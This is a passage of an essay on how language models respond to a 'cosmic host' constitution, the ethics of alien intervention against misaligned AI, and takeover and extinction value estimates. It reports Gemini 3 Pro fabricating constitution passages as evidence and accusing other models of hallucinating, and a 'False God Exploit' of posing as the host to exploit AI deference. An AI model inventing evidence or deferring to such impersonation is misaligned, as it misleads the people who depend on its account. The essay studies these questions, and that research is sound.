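Google's Gemini 3 Pro responded strongly to how likely the constitution said the host was. It chose the host's side 18 percent of the time without a constitution, 35 percent with the 90 percent version, and about 3 percent with the 10 percent version. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 moved slightly away from the host under the 90 percent version. Anthropic's three Claude models each reacted differently, as the table shows in percentage points.

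| Model | Human welfare | Reducing suffering | Cosmic host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −18 | +15 | +4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −14 | +5 | +10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3 | 0 | +3 |

Gemini's 17-point shift is about five of the 30 dilemmas, and Opus 4.6's 3-point shift is about one. If the answers with and without the constitution came from separate sets of 30 dilemmas, the standard error of Gemini's shift would be about 11 points. Using the same dilemmas both times makes the comparison more precise, but differences of a few points between models could easily be noise.

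The experimenter used a third constitution to test whether Gemini was following the argument or just reacting to talk of aliens. It left out aliens, simulations and human welfare, and kept only abstract advice about choosing policies that similar agents could all adopt. Gemini 3 Pro moved even further toward the host, by 25 points, which suggests that the decision theory mattered more than the cosmic language.

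However, the third constitution also left out a rule that preventing severe suffering comes before everything else. That rule could make models less likely to favor the host. In a dilemma called "Empathy Engine", which involves trillions of suffering simulated minds, several models' answers favored the host until the 90 percent constitution added the rule. The answer from one of them, a reasoning version of the Chinese model Qwen3, included the argument that accepting torture would itself destroy the basis for cosmic cooperation. Removing the rule may therefore explain some of Gemini's larger shift.

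Google retired Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, and the experimenter repeated part of the test on its replacement, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new model favored the host less to begin with. It moved 12 points toward the host under the 90 percent constitution and 26 points under the abstract one, the latter almost the same shift as its predecessor's. Google's changes seem to have made the model more cautious about cosmic appeals but no less responsive to the reasoning behind them.

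A separate test used 81 questions about problems like Newcomb's. Under the 90 percent constitution, Gemini 3 Pro's answers moved 29 points toward evidential decision theory, compared with 12 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 for GPT-5.1. Opus 4.5 made this shift while hardly moving toward the host. One version of the open model OLMo 3.1 favored the host more often, but its answers moved toward causal decision theory. A model can evidently learn to favor the host without following the argument for doing so.

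The design has other weaknesses. Language models wrote both the constitutions and the dilemmas, and the stories behind the dilemmas were probably in the models' training data. A prompt may also have much less effect than training a model on the same principles. The experimenter suggests a control using a constitution of similar length and style but with nonsensical reasoning. If Gemini's answers shifted as much with that constitution, the decision theory would not explain the shift. The experimenter also told the models about the host, so the results can't show whether an AI would come to believe in cosmic norms by itself.

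By December 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all released newer models than the ones in these tests, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the tests on the newer models. The project now also includes strategic games and attempts to alter the internal workings of the open model Qwen3-32B to change how it reasons about decisions.

The experimenter also had models discuss the host with one another. Claude Opus 4.1, instructed to be slightly sympathetic to the idea, stopped defending it after just over twenty turns. Some models objected that the host hides a political question, what people want from superintelligence, behind a speculative authority. Gemini warned of a "False God Exploit", in which someone poses as the host to take advantage of an AI's deference.

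Gemini 3 Pro then showed on a small scale how deference can go wrong. In two panel discussions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all three models had the constitution that put the chance of a host at about 10 percent. Gemini insisted that the document expressed near-certainty and made up passages as evidence. The other two quoted the real text back. In one discussion, Gemini never backed down and accused them of hallucinating a more comfortable document. The experimenter could not reproduce the behavior later that month, after Google had retired the model.

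## Whether intervention would be right

A civilization that could stop a misaligned AI on another planet would still have to decide whether it should. Nobody on Earth knows the cosmic norms that might settle the question. But people have long debated when one country may use force inside another, and much of that debate also applies to intervention between planets.

Just war theory is the part of ethics about when and how to fight wars. It requires a just cause, and according to the entry on war in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traditional theorists accept only two: defending yourself or an ally, and rescuing people from atrocities. War must also be a last resort, and whoever starts it must have the authority to do so. In *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014), the philosopher Thomas Hurka describes two further tests, both about a war's results. A war with no reasonable hope of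 success is wrong because its destruction serves no purpose. Even a successful war is wrong if its destruction is out of proportion to its benefits.

*The Responsibility to Protect*, a 2001 report by an international commission, applies similar tests to rescuing people by force. Canada set up the commission after foreign governments failed to stop the genocide in Rwanda and then disagreed over NATO's intervention in Kosovo. The commission would permit military force only against large-scale killing or ethnic cleansing that is happening or about to happen.

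### Three cases

The table applies the tests to an AI that is about to kill its makers, one that has killed them and is expanding, and one that harms nobody but uses up empty space.

| Test | About to kill its makers | Has killed them and is expanding | Harms nobody, uses empty space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just cause | Yes | Only if there will be more victims | No |
| Last resort | If a warning or a bargain is too unlikely to work | If the AI won't agree to avoid inhabited worlds | No, since others can trade with it |
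| Proportionality | If most of the makers survive | Depends on who else gets hurt | No |
| Prospect of success | Good only for someone already nearby | Poor once it holds a galaxy | Poor once it holds a galaxy |
| Legitimate authority | The makers could consent | Species in its path could consent | No victim to act for |

An AI about to kill eight billion people would give outsiders about as clear a cause for intervening as there could be, but it is hard to say when such a threat becomes imminent. If outsiders destroyed every civilization that had a 10 percent chance of building a murderous AI, they would destroy, on average, nine harmless civilizations for each dangerous one. According to the Stanford entry, attacking before an enemy has any realistic plan could be right in principle, but in practice people nearly always overestimate what force will achieve.

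An intervention can be a last resort even if some gentler options haven't been tried. If a gentler option is less likely to work, you have to weigh its lower harm against its lower odds. Suppose outsiders have machines in the solar system and time for one attempt. A strike on the AI would kill a billion people and work 90 percent of the time, and if it failed everyone else would die too, so the expected death toll is 1.7 billion. A warning to the humans would kill nobody, and would do better than the strike if it worked more than about 79 percent of the time. If killing bystanders is worse than failing to save them, as most people think, the outsiders should choose the warning even at somewhat lower odds.

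Once an AI has killed its makers, only protecting future victims could justify a war against it. The killing is strong evidence of what the AI will do next, but there may be no future victims. An AI from Earth could reach about 2 × 10²¹ stars. If civilizations arise once per 10²⁰ stars, it could reach about 20 of them, but if they arise once per 10³⁰ stars, it would almost certainly reach no one. The AI may also depend on conscious minds it created after the killing. An attacker would have to treat them as civilians, since they took no part in it.

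The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), considers something close to the harmless case. "Clippy" is the AI that wants only paperclips. Carlsmith imagines a sect of people who also love paperclips but are kind and obey the law. They work hard, grow rich fairly, and eventually turn most of the universe into paperclips, while everyone else keeps a large and secure space of their own. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste. But nobody owned the galaxies they used, so the dispute is more like two countries racing to settle uninhabited land than a country resisting an invasion, and it doesn't justify the same violence.

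Some philosophers defend wars that the global poor might fight against the rich. The Stanford entry objects that such wars would fail and hurt the people they were meant to help. But an AI would lose its claim to be harmless if it took the last free energy while another species was running out of it.

Authority is the hardest test to carry over, because civilizations in space have no equivalent of the Security Council. The commission wanted the Council to approve any intervention, with the General Assembly or a regional organization as a fallback. It also thought that wide support, including from the victims, makes it more likely that the interveners really want to end the suffering. Looking for such support would be a useful check on a rescuer who stands to gain a galaxy. A rescuer with good intentions could hold the galaxy in trust for any surviving humans.

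### Reasons to leave others alone

John Stuart Mill made the classic case against intervening in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859). He thought a country should generally not help foreigners overthrow their own tyrant. He argued that people stay free only if they value freedom enough to fight for it, and that fighting for it develops the habits they need to keep it. If outsiders win it for them, they will probably lose it to another tyrant.

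This argument doesn't work for an AI that is about to kill everyone. Humans couldn't beat a superintelligence however brave they were, and they would learn nothing from a struggle that killed them all. The argument works better at an earlier stage. A species that outsiders had saved from one reckless AI might build another. If it had an even chance of doing so each century, it would have about one chance in a thousand of going ten centuries without building another. The rescuers would have to stay on as guardians unless the species had learned to be careful.

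Mill also made an exception for foreign rule. When the Hungarians seemed likely to win their fight against Austria, Russia sent an army to crush them, and Mill thought England would have been right to threaten to join the Hungarian side. He wrote that "intervention to enforce non-intervention is always rightful, always moral, if not always prudent". A superintelligence that no longer needs anyone's help is more like the Russian army than a native tyrant. It is native in the sense that humans built it, but a native tyrant needs the help of at least some of the people.

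Mill's rule applied only among "civilized" nations. He considered despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it improved them, as Imperial & Global Forum's *J. S. Mill, the Prime Directive, and the Theory of Moral Intervention* recounts. A civilization a million years older than ours might consider all of humanity barbarians.

The same essay contrasts Mill with the Prime Directive of *Star Trek*, which forbids interference in the normal development of alien societies. A longer version of the rule, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Toward a New 'Prime Directive'* (2012), forbids officers to break it even to save their own lives. Under this version, interference includes giving advanced knowledge to a society that can't handle it wisely, so even a warning about AI might break the rule. The rule is fictional, but it reflects a serious worry that a young species meeting a much older one may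 never find out what it would have become by itself.

Extinction also ends that development. Someone could reply that replacement by AI is a normal stage in the life of a technological species, and that outsiders should respect it like any other stage. I don't think it matters much whether replacement is normal, because willingly handing over your world to a successor is different from being killed for it.

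Outsiders may also misread what they see. Some civilizations might hand power to their AIs willingly, and from a distance this might look just like a takeover. Suppose interveners prevent half of the real takeovers they act against and ruin a fifth of the willing handovers. If preventing a takeover does as much good as ruining a handover does harm, intervening does more harm than good unless more than about 29 percent of the cases are real takeovers. Bostrom points out that third parties in human wars can help by sending aid or proposing a settlement, but that clumsy meddling does damage and can draw the meddler into the war.

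### The case for rescue

Crisis Group, which works to prevent wars, prefers to speak of a "responsibility to protect" rather than a "right to intervene", to focus attention on the people who need help. Humans facing extermination would be very unlikely to object that a rescuer had disturbed their development.

Whether a civilization is obliged to help, rather than merely permitted to, depends on what it knows and can do. The commission's verdict on Rwanda is harsh because UN officials knew that people connected to the government were planning genocide, UN troops were already there, and workable plans existed. A hidden watcher in the outer solar system could be in the same position, and its inaction would be very hard to defend. A civilization a billion light-years away has no such duty, because it can't help.

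The commission put prevention ahead of force, so a civilization watching us would have to warn us long before it attacked. It also held that those who intervene must help rebuild afterwards. In Bosnia, the UN declared Srebrenica a "safe area" and then failed to stop the massacre of thousands of people who had taken shelter there. A civilization that disabled one AI but let the next destroy us would likewise have promised protection and failed to provide it.

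The strongest reason to intervene against an AI that has already won may be the minds it goes on to create. Pain seems to be an efficient way to steer an animal's behavior, and an AI that didn't care about suffering might build workers that feel it. If it ran 10¹⁵ of them and one in a thousand suffered badly, there would be a trillion victims, over a hundred times the number of people alive today. Carlsmith favors tolerance for paperclip lovers, but not if they create victims like these. Parents may not torture their children in private, and Carlsmith thinks people may not torture digital minds on a home computer either. So outsiders can't conclude that an AI is harmless just because the space it took was empty, since it could create suffering minds there.

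### What the AI could be owed

The AI might have moral claims of its own. Paul Christiano, who has written about when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable, treats whether an AI can suffer and whether it would be good if the AI got what it wanted as separate questions. A conscious AI could deserve kindness and still want to fill the universe with something worthless. Christiano finds comparing AIs to corporations just as accurate as the common comparison to our children, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of something like profit. Companies could also design AIs to seem sympathetic, which would make it harder to notice the ones that deserve sympathy.

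Christiano calls an AI a "good successor" if giving it control would be better than a gamble with a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 percent chance of extinction. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor's future must be worth more than 90 percent as much as an aligned AI's. He guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would make up for about a quarter of the value humans lose by failing at alignment, but thought further reflection could move the figure to zero or above 90 percent. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that people often give low estimates because they picture a paperclip maximizer. A real AI might have richer experiences than ours, or care more about the welfare of others than most people do.

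To show that some unaligned minds would be good successors, Christiano describes a plan that he admits is insane. Humans simulate a planet until a civilization evolves on it, then give that civilization control of the real world. If everyone did this, each civilization would lose its home and get another in somebody else's universe, and none would have to risk extinction by building an AI. Selfish civilizations would accept a new world without giving up their own, so humans would first check whether the simulated civilization would hand over its world to another. If only one in ten would, humans would need about ten simulations to find one. Christiano still strongly prefers an aligned AI, because it gives people more time to think before they do anything irreversible.

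Human goals would be as foreign to an alien civilization as the AI's, so it couldn't side with humans merely because the AI wants something else. It could, however, object to the AI killing its makers or being about to. Carlsmith makes the same distinction in a series of essays on how agents with different values should share power. On this view, other agents' preferences deserve some weight in themselves. Carlsmith is open to extending this to AIs that aren't conscious, partly because we understand consciousness so poorly. Aliens might care about some feature of minds other than consciousness and find that humans lack it.

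If the AI is conscious, the interveners should count harm to it as a real loss, use the gentlest means that will work, and accept its surrender. An aggressor loses some protection against being harmed. As Carlsmith notes, you may kill five people who break into your house to murder you, if you have to, but you may not run over five people on the way to the hospital to save your own life. The interveners may therefore use the force needed to stop the AI, but no more. If its goals are harmless, such as making paperclips, the victors could let it pursue them on a planet or two.

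Carlsmith adds that the makers may have created the AI carelessly and for poor reasons. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if AIs deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to develop AI without either building dangerous ones or mistreating them. An AI that fought its way out of forced labor has a better case than one that killed people for their atoms. Outsiders who arrived during such a conflict might do best to demand a compromise, as Mill thought neighboring countries could when a civil war was deadlocked.

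### Stopping and punishing

Stopping an AI prevents further harm, while punishing it means making it worse off for what it has already done. A civilization wants punishment if it would still want to hurt the AI even when it could make the AI permanently harmless without hurting it.

Punishing a misaligned AI would usually deter others only if they predicted the punishment themselves, because news of it would arrive far too late. A sophisticated AI may also ignore threats altogether. If the policy deters one AI in a thousand, civilizations that punish AIs as a deterrent have to carry out 999 punishments for every species they save. Matolcsi rejects torturing AIs to influence them, and thinks it wrong to deliberately bring about what another agent most dislikes, even if that agent isn't conscious.

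The other possible ground is that the AI deserves to suffer. It didn't choose the goals its training gave it, but people don't choose their upbringing either, and courts still hold them responsible if they knew what they were doing and could have acted otherwise. A superintelligence that killed everyone to avoid a month's delay certainly knew what it was doing. It is less clear whether it could have acted otherwise, because a mind that cares only about paperclips may be unable to treat someone's wish to live as a reason for anything.

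Time further weakens the case for punishment. After a billion years the AI may have rewritten itself beyond recognition, or split into countless copies that never saw Earth, and punishing those versions would be like jailing a murderer's distant descendants. If the AI isn't conscious, nobody would suffer the punishment. Outsiders have good reason to confine the AI while it is dangerous and to return what it stole if anyone is left to receive it, but little reason to do more.

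### Whether test simulations wrong anyone

Matolcsi's scheme, in which successful humans simulate AI takeovers and reward the AIs that spare people, puts simulated people in danger to protect real ones. Suppose the humans run a thousand simulations with eight billion conscious people in each. In one simulation out of a hundred, the AI kills a tenth of the population before anyone stops it. The expected toll is eight billion deaths, as many as the scheme would prevent by saving one Earth.

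The simulators could reduce the number of deaths by running fewer simulations with larger rewards, which a perfect maximizer would find just as attractive. Ten simulations would bring the expected number down to 80 million. Bostrom notes that simulators may also be able to continue the lives of people who died inside a simulation, though those people would still have experienced the terror. Or the simulators could fill the world with simulated people who have no inner life, if the AI couldn't tell the difference.

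Giving someone life doesn't entitle you to leave them alone with a murderer, even if, as a defender of the scheme could argue, the simulated people would never have existed without it and most of them will be glad they did. At the least, the simulators would owe the survivors a home after the test. For a thousand simulations that means eight trillion people, whom a civilization with billions of galaxies could house.

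The AI also has grounds for complaint, because its simulators made it dangerous, lied to it about where it was and then judged it for what it did. Matolcsi's treatment of AIs that mainly want to survive is the hardest part to justify. An AI that spared everybody but kept power for itself would have a 50 percent chance of being shut down, only to make handing over power more attractive. If such an AI is conscious, moving it to the retirement server that Matolcsi suggests elsewhere would be much fairer.

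If the simulators instead waited for a naturally evolved species, they would create no victims. But they would then be in a position like the UN's in Rwanda, with full knowledge of what was coming and forces already in place.

### What Earth's own AI may do to others

An AI that serves humans perfectly is still an alien AI to every other species. Carlsmith thinks we should try to be the kind of agents that aliens would not be afraid to create.

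If humans may send their AI to settle empty galaxies, then a harmless paperclip maximizer may settle them too. Both have to make sure the galaxies are empty, and Carlsmith concedes that talk of unclaimed land has an ugly colonial history. Planets with simple life are a harder case. Settlers could, for example, leave alone every planet with complex organisms, and would give up very little if such planets are rare.

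Carlsmith thinks that if our AI found a peaceful civilization that spent all its resources on paperclips, the AI should mostly leave that civilization alone, no matter how much better we could use the material. It would be different if the civilization were hurting someone. In Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide*, humans meet aliens who eat their own conscious children. The humans decide to intervene, but they look for a way to save the children while preserving as much of the aliens' culture as possible.

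Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer belonging to very slow aliens, whose society had something like factory farming. Fridman agreed that he would not kill them all to escape. But he might well want to stop the farms. If that would justify taking some control from the aliens, an AI on Earth could give the same reason for taking some control from us.

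## What other civilizations do to the value of preventing a takeover

Many people who worry about takeover are thinking mostly of the distant future, and they usually count Earth and every galaxy the winning AI could reach as lost. If other civilizations will settle many of those galaxies anyway, neither humans nor the AI would get them.

### How much space is at stake

In *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, Finnveden estimates the chance that a planet produces an expanding civilization, using the self-indication assumption, which favors theories with more observers like us. Finnveden counts about 17 quadrillion planets that could have produced a civilization early enough and close enough to reach the Milky Way by now. None did, so the chance per planet can't be much more than one in 10 quadrillion. Finnveden's median estimate is close to that limit, at about one in 26 quadrillion.

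Finnveden then simulated the settlement of a sphere 40 billion light-years in radius, using about 100,000 points to represent some 400 billion galaxies. Civilizations appear at random, spread at 80 percent of the speed of light, and keep every point they reach first. On average, other civilizations have settled 95 percent of the space that Earth's probes could reach by the time the probes get there. Of the remaining 5 percent, other civilizations would later have reached about 70 percent if nobody had come from Earth, and about 30 percent would have stayed empty. The 70 and 30 percent figures come from the essay's summary, while the main simulation gives 64 and 36 percent.

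The 5 percent is an average over very different universes. At the median rate, Earth's probes are first to only half a percent of the space they could reach, and others eventually arrive at almost all of that. The average is higher because Earth gets far more in emptier universes.

These estimates assume that travel between galaxies is possible, that no aliens are hiding here already, and that expanding civilizations never die out. They also assume defense dominance, so whoever arrives first keeps the space. When Finnveden varied the speed of travel, the history of planet formation and the time civilizations take to evolve, the share that others would later reach stayed between roughly 50 and 80 percent.

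The choice of anthropic assumption matters much more. Under the self-sampling assumption, the Center on Long-Term Risk estimates an 85 percent chance that humans will never have expanding neighbors. If humans would get the whole reachable universe in that case and 5 percent of it otherwise, then nearly all the space they can expect to get is in universes where they are alone. Other civilizations would eventually take only about 0.6 percent of that expected space if humans didn't.

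### Comparing the outcomes

Suppose a unit of the space that Earth's probes would reach first is worth 1 if humans use it with the help of aligned AI, a if aliens use it, m if a misaligned AI uses it, and 0 if it stays empty.

If humans die out and leave no AI behind, aliens eventually get 70 percent of this space, so the average unit is worth 0.7a. If a misaligned AI takes over and spreads as humans would have, the average unit is worth m. Preventing extinction therefore gains 1 − 0.7a, and preventing a takeover gains 1 − m.

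Aliens make extinction less bad, but they don't change the gap in value between an aligned future and a takeover, because in both cases someone from Earth reaches the space first. They can also make takeover worse than extinction, which it is when m is below 0.7a.

| Assumed worth of each future | Gain from preventing extinction | Gain from preventing takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Aliens as good as humans, AI worthless (a = 1, m = 0) | 0.30 | 1.00 |
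| Aliens half as good, AI worthless (a = 0.5, m = 0) | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Aliens worthless, AI a quarter as good (a = 0, m = 0.25) | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Aliens half as good, AI does as much harm as humans do good (a = 0.5, m = −1) | 0.65 | 2.00 |

The table compares extinction with an aligned future, but humans who avoid a nuclear war might still lose to an AI later. If the chance of that is t and the AI's future is worthless, survival is worth only 1 − t times as much as an aligned future. Someone who thinks aliens are as good as humans, and puts t above 30 percent, would have to conclude that the galaxies would be put to better use if humans died out before losing to an AI. Soares rejects the idea of destroying ourselves and hoping that aliens will settle our part of the universe, because aliens would probably make much worse use of it. The calculation also gives no weight to the eight billion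 people who would die.

### When others intervene

So far the AI has kept everything it reached first. Suppose instead that other civilizations recover a fraction q of it. The gap between alignment and takeover is then

1 − (1 − q)m − qa.

Intervention narrows the gap by q(a − m), where q is the share of the AI's territory that the interveners recover, and a and m are the values of a unit of space under the interveners and under the AI. It therefore helps only if the interveners would use the space better than the AI. If a is 0.7 and m is zero, recovering a tenth of the territory narrows the gap from 1 to 0.93. To halve the gap, they would have to recover about 71 percent, which is very unlikely if defense is as strong as Millidge argues. If they gave the space to surviving humans, it would be worth 1 per unit instead of a.

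Intervention that works through the AI's beliefs makes even less difference on this measure. If it led the AI to give humans a millionth of its territory, the gap would narrow only from 1 to 0.999999. To raise m noticeably, outsiders would have to influence what the AI does with all its galaxies, for example by giving it a reason not to create suffering minds.

A takeover could also affect the space that other civilizations settle first. Finnveden estimates that they would hold 19 times as much of the reachable universe as Earth's AI. If a hostile AI made their territory just 1 percent less valuable, for example by forcing them to spend more on defense, the loss would be 0.19a for every unit the AI held. Humans could be better neighbors. Finnveden imagines aliens who experiment on minds without caring whether those minds suffer, and suggests that humans might pay the aliens to use something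 like anesthesia.

### The civ-saturation hypothesis

In *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, Riché (2025) asks whether estimates like these should change what people work on. The civ-saturation hypothesis is that we should make decisions as if expanding civilizations will claim most of the resources that humans could have had, whether or not humans ever settle space. *Other civilizations would claim 84% of our cosmic resources* gives 84 percent as its best guess, based on the Center on Long-Term Risk's model, and Finnveden's 64 percent as a conservative figure.

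Both numbers depend on decision theory. If you assume your choice also determines what your exact copies elsewhere do, crowded universes matter a lot because they contain more of your copies. If you count only what you cause yourself, the universes that matter most are those where humans are alone and have the most space to gain or lose. Riché finds the hypothesis mostly wrong on this second view.

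Other considerations could change the estimate. Earth should stay habitable for another one or two billion years, so if humans died out, a new intelligent species might evolve here and settle space in our place. It would have little chance of doing so after a takeover. But any civilization that settled space later would find less to use, because stars would keep burning in the meantime.

*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes two philosophers who disagree about how common aliens are. William MacAskill thinks one could reasonably put a 90 percent chance on aliens settling the systems that humans would have settled. Toby Ord replied that we are more likely to be alone in the part of the universe we can affect.

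Riché adds a civ-similarity hypothesis, that a civilization from Earth would do about as much good with each unit of resources as other expanding civilizations would. The hypothesis compares averages, and Earth's average includes the chance that a misaligned AI ends up running our civilization. If both hypotheses hold, it hardly matters whether anyone from Earth settles space, but it still matters a lot who does it and how well.

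People who give great weight to the far future usually try to raise the chance that humans settle space *and* have an aligned AI. Riché would have them raise the chance of alignment *given* that someone from Earth settles space. AI safety work that mainly helps civilization survive would then be a lower priority for the sake of the far future, as would preventing nuclear war and pandemics, though that would still save people alive today. Keeping a misaligned AI from leaving Earth, perhaps by training early systems not to have space colonization as a goal, would become a higher priority.

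To see how the two aims differ, suppose there is a 30 percent chance of an aligned future, a 50 percent chance that a misaligned AI settles space, and a 20 percent chance that humans die out and nobody from Earth settles space. Let m be zero and a be 0.7. In each row of the table, ten percentage points of probability move from one outcome to another.

| Where the ten points move | Chance of alignment, given that someone from Earth settles space | Gain if nobody else would come | Gain if others would reach 70 percent |
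|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5% | 0 | 0 |
| From extinction to survival, with the same odds of alignment | 37.5% | 0.038 | −0.012 |
| From takeover to an AI that never leaves Earth | 42.9% | 0 | 0.049 |
| From takeover to alignment | 50% | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Aligning the AI produces the largest gain in both columns. Keeping a misaligned AI at home is worth about half as much if others would use the space, and nothing if they wouldn't. Keeping it there would do harm if the AI's future were worth more than 0.49, because the AI would then use the space better than whoever came later.

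### What alien and AI futures might be worth

Nobody has good evidence about a or m, because we know of only one technological species and have never seen what an unchecked superintelligence does with a galaxy.

In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, Soares puts m near zero. Soares expects that an AI would, by default, turn the reachable universe into a "valueless wasteland", up to the borders that distant alien superintelligences defend. Soares would welcome digital minds with unfamiliar desires and hopes to meet aliens who challenge our idea of what is good, so this view doesn't come from wanting today's human values to last forever.

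Even so, Soares's tentative estimate of *a* is very low. He thinks aliens would probably do much better than leaving space empty, but orders of magnitude worse than even humans who never built a superintelligence. One reason is that consciousness may be an accident of our evolution, and he gives only about a one in three or one in four chance that many advanced alien species have it. If *a* is 0.01, a unit of space is worth 0.007 after extinction and nothing after a takeover, so the two are almost equally bad.

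Some of the arriving aliens will be AIs that overthrew their makers, which also affects the value of a. Soares wildly guesses that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If those AIs are worthless and the other civilizations are as good as ours, a is about 0.67.

Other people give higher values. In an online debate about takeover, one participant valued alien control at 50 to 90 percent as much as human control, and control by AIs that had taken over at 10 to 30 percent. The other, who thought people worried too much about the human species, valued control by unaligned AI at 15 percent, so they disagreed less about m than they had thought. Using the first participant's midpoints, a unit is worth 0.49 after extinction and 0.2 after takeover. Christiano's rough guess, mentioned earlier, puts m at about a quarter, so takeover would be worse than extinction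 only if a is above about 0.36.

*The convergent path to the stars* gives a reason to think that a is close to 1. It suggests that evolution and a series of races, in which the winner takes nearly everything, leave only certain kinds of species able to shape an expanding civilization, so those species might have similar values. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, thinks humans are probably more compassionate than a random alien species, but notes that a species like bonobos might do better than us. DiGiovanni weighs humanity's growing concern for outsiders against factory farming, genocide and our unusual aggression for a primate. If humans are worse than average, a is above 1.

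*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues for a high m. Octopuses and humans are probably both conscious, though their last common ancestor was a flatworm that lived over 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose separately in each, it may not be rare, and advanced AIs may have it too. AIs trained on human writing would also pick up many human ideas about what is valuable. Most humans aren't trying to fill the universe with happy beings, so they might spend their galaxies mainly on their own consumption. A total utilitarian could therefore think that alignment makes little difference. Christiano has argued against relying on such side effects, because an AI is unlikely to produce much of what we value unless someone is aiming for it.

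Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that future AIs may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, because present models are already more patient, honest and selfless than people. But m depends on how good an AI is if it takes over, and the essay grants that a takeover would suggest that alignment had completely failed. Seizing power would likewise be evidence against a human's values. If preventing an AI takeover only lets a dictator take over with an obedient AI, the resulting future may be worth much less than 1.

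### If you care chiefly about people alive now

Most of this makes little difference to someone who cares chiefly about people alive today, because happy aliens in a distant galaxy don't make up for anyone's death. To them, extinction is a total loss, and a takeover is bad mainly because of the people it kills or mistreats. If a takeover would kill half of all people, as Redwood Research guesses, it is about half as bad as extinction, provided the survivors live well. On the cosmic measure, however, takeover is worse than extinction whenever m is below 0.7a.

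Intervention also matters much more on this view, because these people want little from the AI except that it spare Earth. Suppose the AI's fear of judgment, or payment from aliens, lowered the expected share of people killed from 50 to 45 percent. That would save 400 million people on average and make preventing a takeover a tenth less valuable. On the cosmic measure, the same change would have almost no effect on the value of preventing a takeover.

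Alignment is clearly valuable to people alive now, but delaying AI to achieve it may not be. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* points out that advanced AI could make people much richer and help them live longer, so some would die waiting for it. In a model by the economist Chad Jones, a one-in-three chance of extinction can be worth accepting if extra wealth keeps improving well-being quickly enough. If wealth matters much less once people are rich, the acceptable risk is far lower, unless AI also extends lives.

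A short delay could still save lives if it made AI much safer. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Even if AI would have saved all of them, a one-year delay would save more lives in expectation than it lost if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.75 percentage points.

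## What could be done differently now

Aliens, simulators or future AIs would make most of the choices in this subject, but the people building AI today can make a few. They can develop AI faster or slower, warn other civilizations, promise AIs a reward, change how they train AIs, or try to limit what AIs think about. Finnveden wrote in 2023 that AI progress was fast and that people might soon have unusual opportunities to help or harm what misaligned AIs value. If so, a proposal that needs a decade of research may come too late for the systems it concerns.

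### Building superintelligence sooner or later

Bostrom thinks the cosmic host may want humans to build superintelligence. Humans know little about cosmic norms, often lack any motive to follow them, and can do almost nothing beyond one planet. A superintelligence could work out the norms and act on them across a region of space, giving the host influence in a place it may be unable to reach. This assumes the host expects our superintelligence to behave at least decently toward others.

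A delay in building superintelligence would hardly matter in itself to such a host, since a century is negligible on an astronomical timescale. But a host that cares about people alive now would take into account the 60 million who die each year, and it might also care about digital minds. Bostrom suggests that the number of digital minds may be doubling every year or so. If so, a one-year pause just before superintelligence could more than double the total time they had lived by then.

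Bostrom worries more that delay could mean nobody ever builds superintelligence. He considers the present yearly risk of extinction quite low but expects new weapons and biotechnology to raise it. He is less sure that the risk of permanent stagnation is low, because AI may soon let a regime censor dissent automatically and catch dissenters with lie detectors. People might not notice when stagnation became irreversible, since progress could continue long after the damage that eventually stops it, and the cause of that damage may lie even further back.

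Bostrom compares two six-month pauses to show that some delays are riskier than others. In one, a developer with a lead of about a year works out how to build superintelligence, then voluntarily waits while it double-checks its safety mechanisms. Competitors eventually catch up, which limits how long this pause can last. In the other, campaigners persuade world leaders to ban anyone from running advanced AI models shortly before superintelligence becomes possible. This ban is more likely to become permanent, because during those six months opinion may harden and the agencies enforcing it may gain power.

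The ban looks better if the safety checks fail. The lone developer could extend its pause, but only for about another six months before a competitor caught up. It would then have to launch a system it knew to be unsafe or let the competitor overtake it. Governments could extend their ban until someone fixed the problem. Bostrom dislikes that a ban can be extended, but in this case that is what would make it useful.

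Bostrom doesn't claim to know how timing would affect the AI's character. Waiting gives researchers longer to solve alignment, but it may also let spare computing power build up. The AI could then improve more explosively after the breakthrough, leaving researchers less time to correct it. He is also unsure whether an AI aligned with humans would suit the host better than an unaligned one.

His conclusion is therefore quite narrow. Other things being equal, the host would dislike a delay that significantly raised the chance of never building superintelligence, but it might otherwise prefer humans to solve alignment first. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that someone eventually builds superintelligence and a 50 percent chance that it turns out cooperative if they do. A pause that raised the chance of cooperation to 55 percent would benefit the host unless it lowered the chance of building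 superintelligence below about 86 percent. This assumes that an uncooperative superintelligence is worth nothing to the host. If the host considers one worse than no superintelligence at all, it should accept a pause with an even greater risk that superintelligence is never built.

If there is no host, hurrying on its behalf brings no benefit to offset any extra risk of takeover. Matolcsi would like a very long pause, until a smarter and better coordinated generation could decide whether to try again, which is the kind of delay a host would supposedly dislike most.

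Naudé, an economist, wants to accelerate AI because he thinks an alien superintelligence may eventually destroy humanity if humans never build one, while building one gives them at least a small chance of survival. He also wants high economic growth until humans can expand into the galaxy. He compares a civilization that stalls too early to Easter Island, whose society collapsed after its people could no longer build ocean-going canoes.

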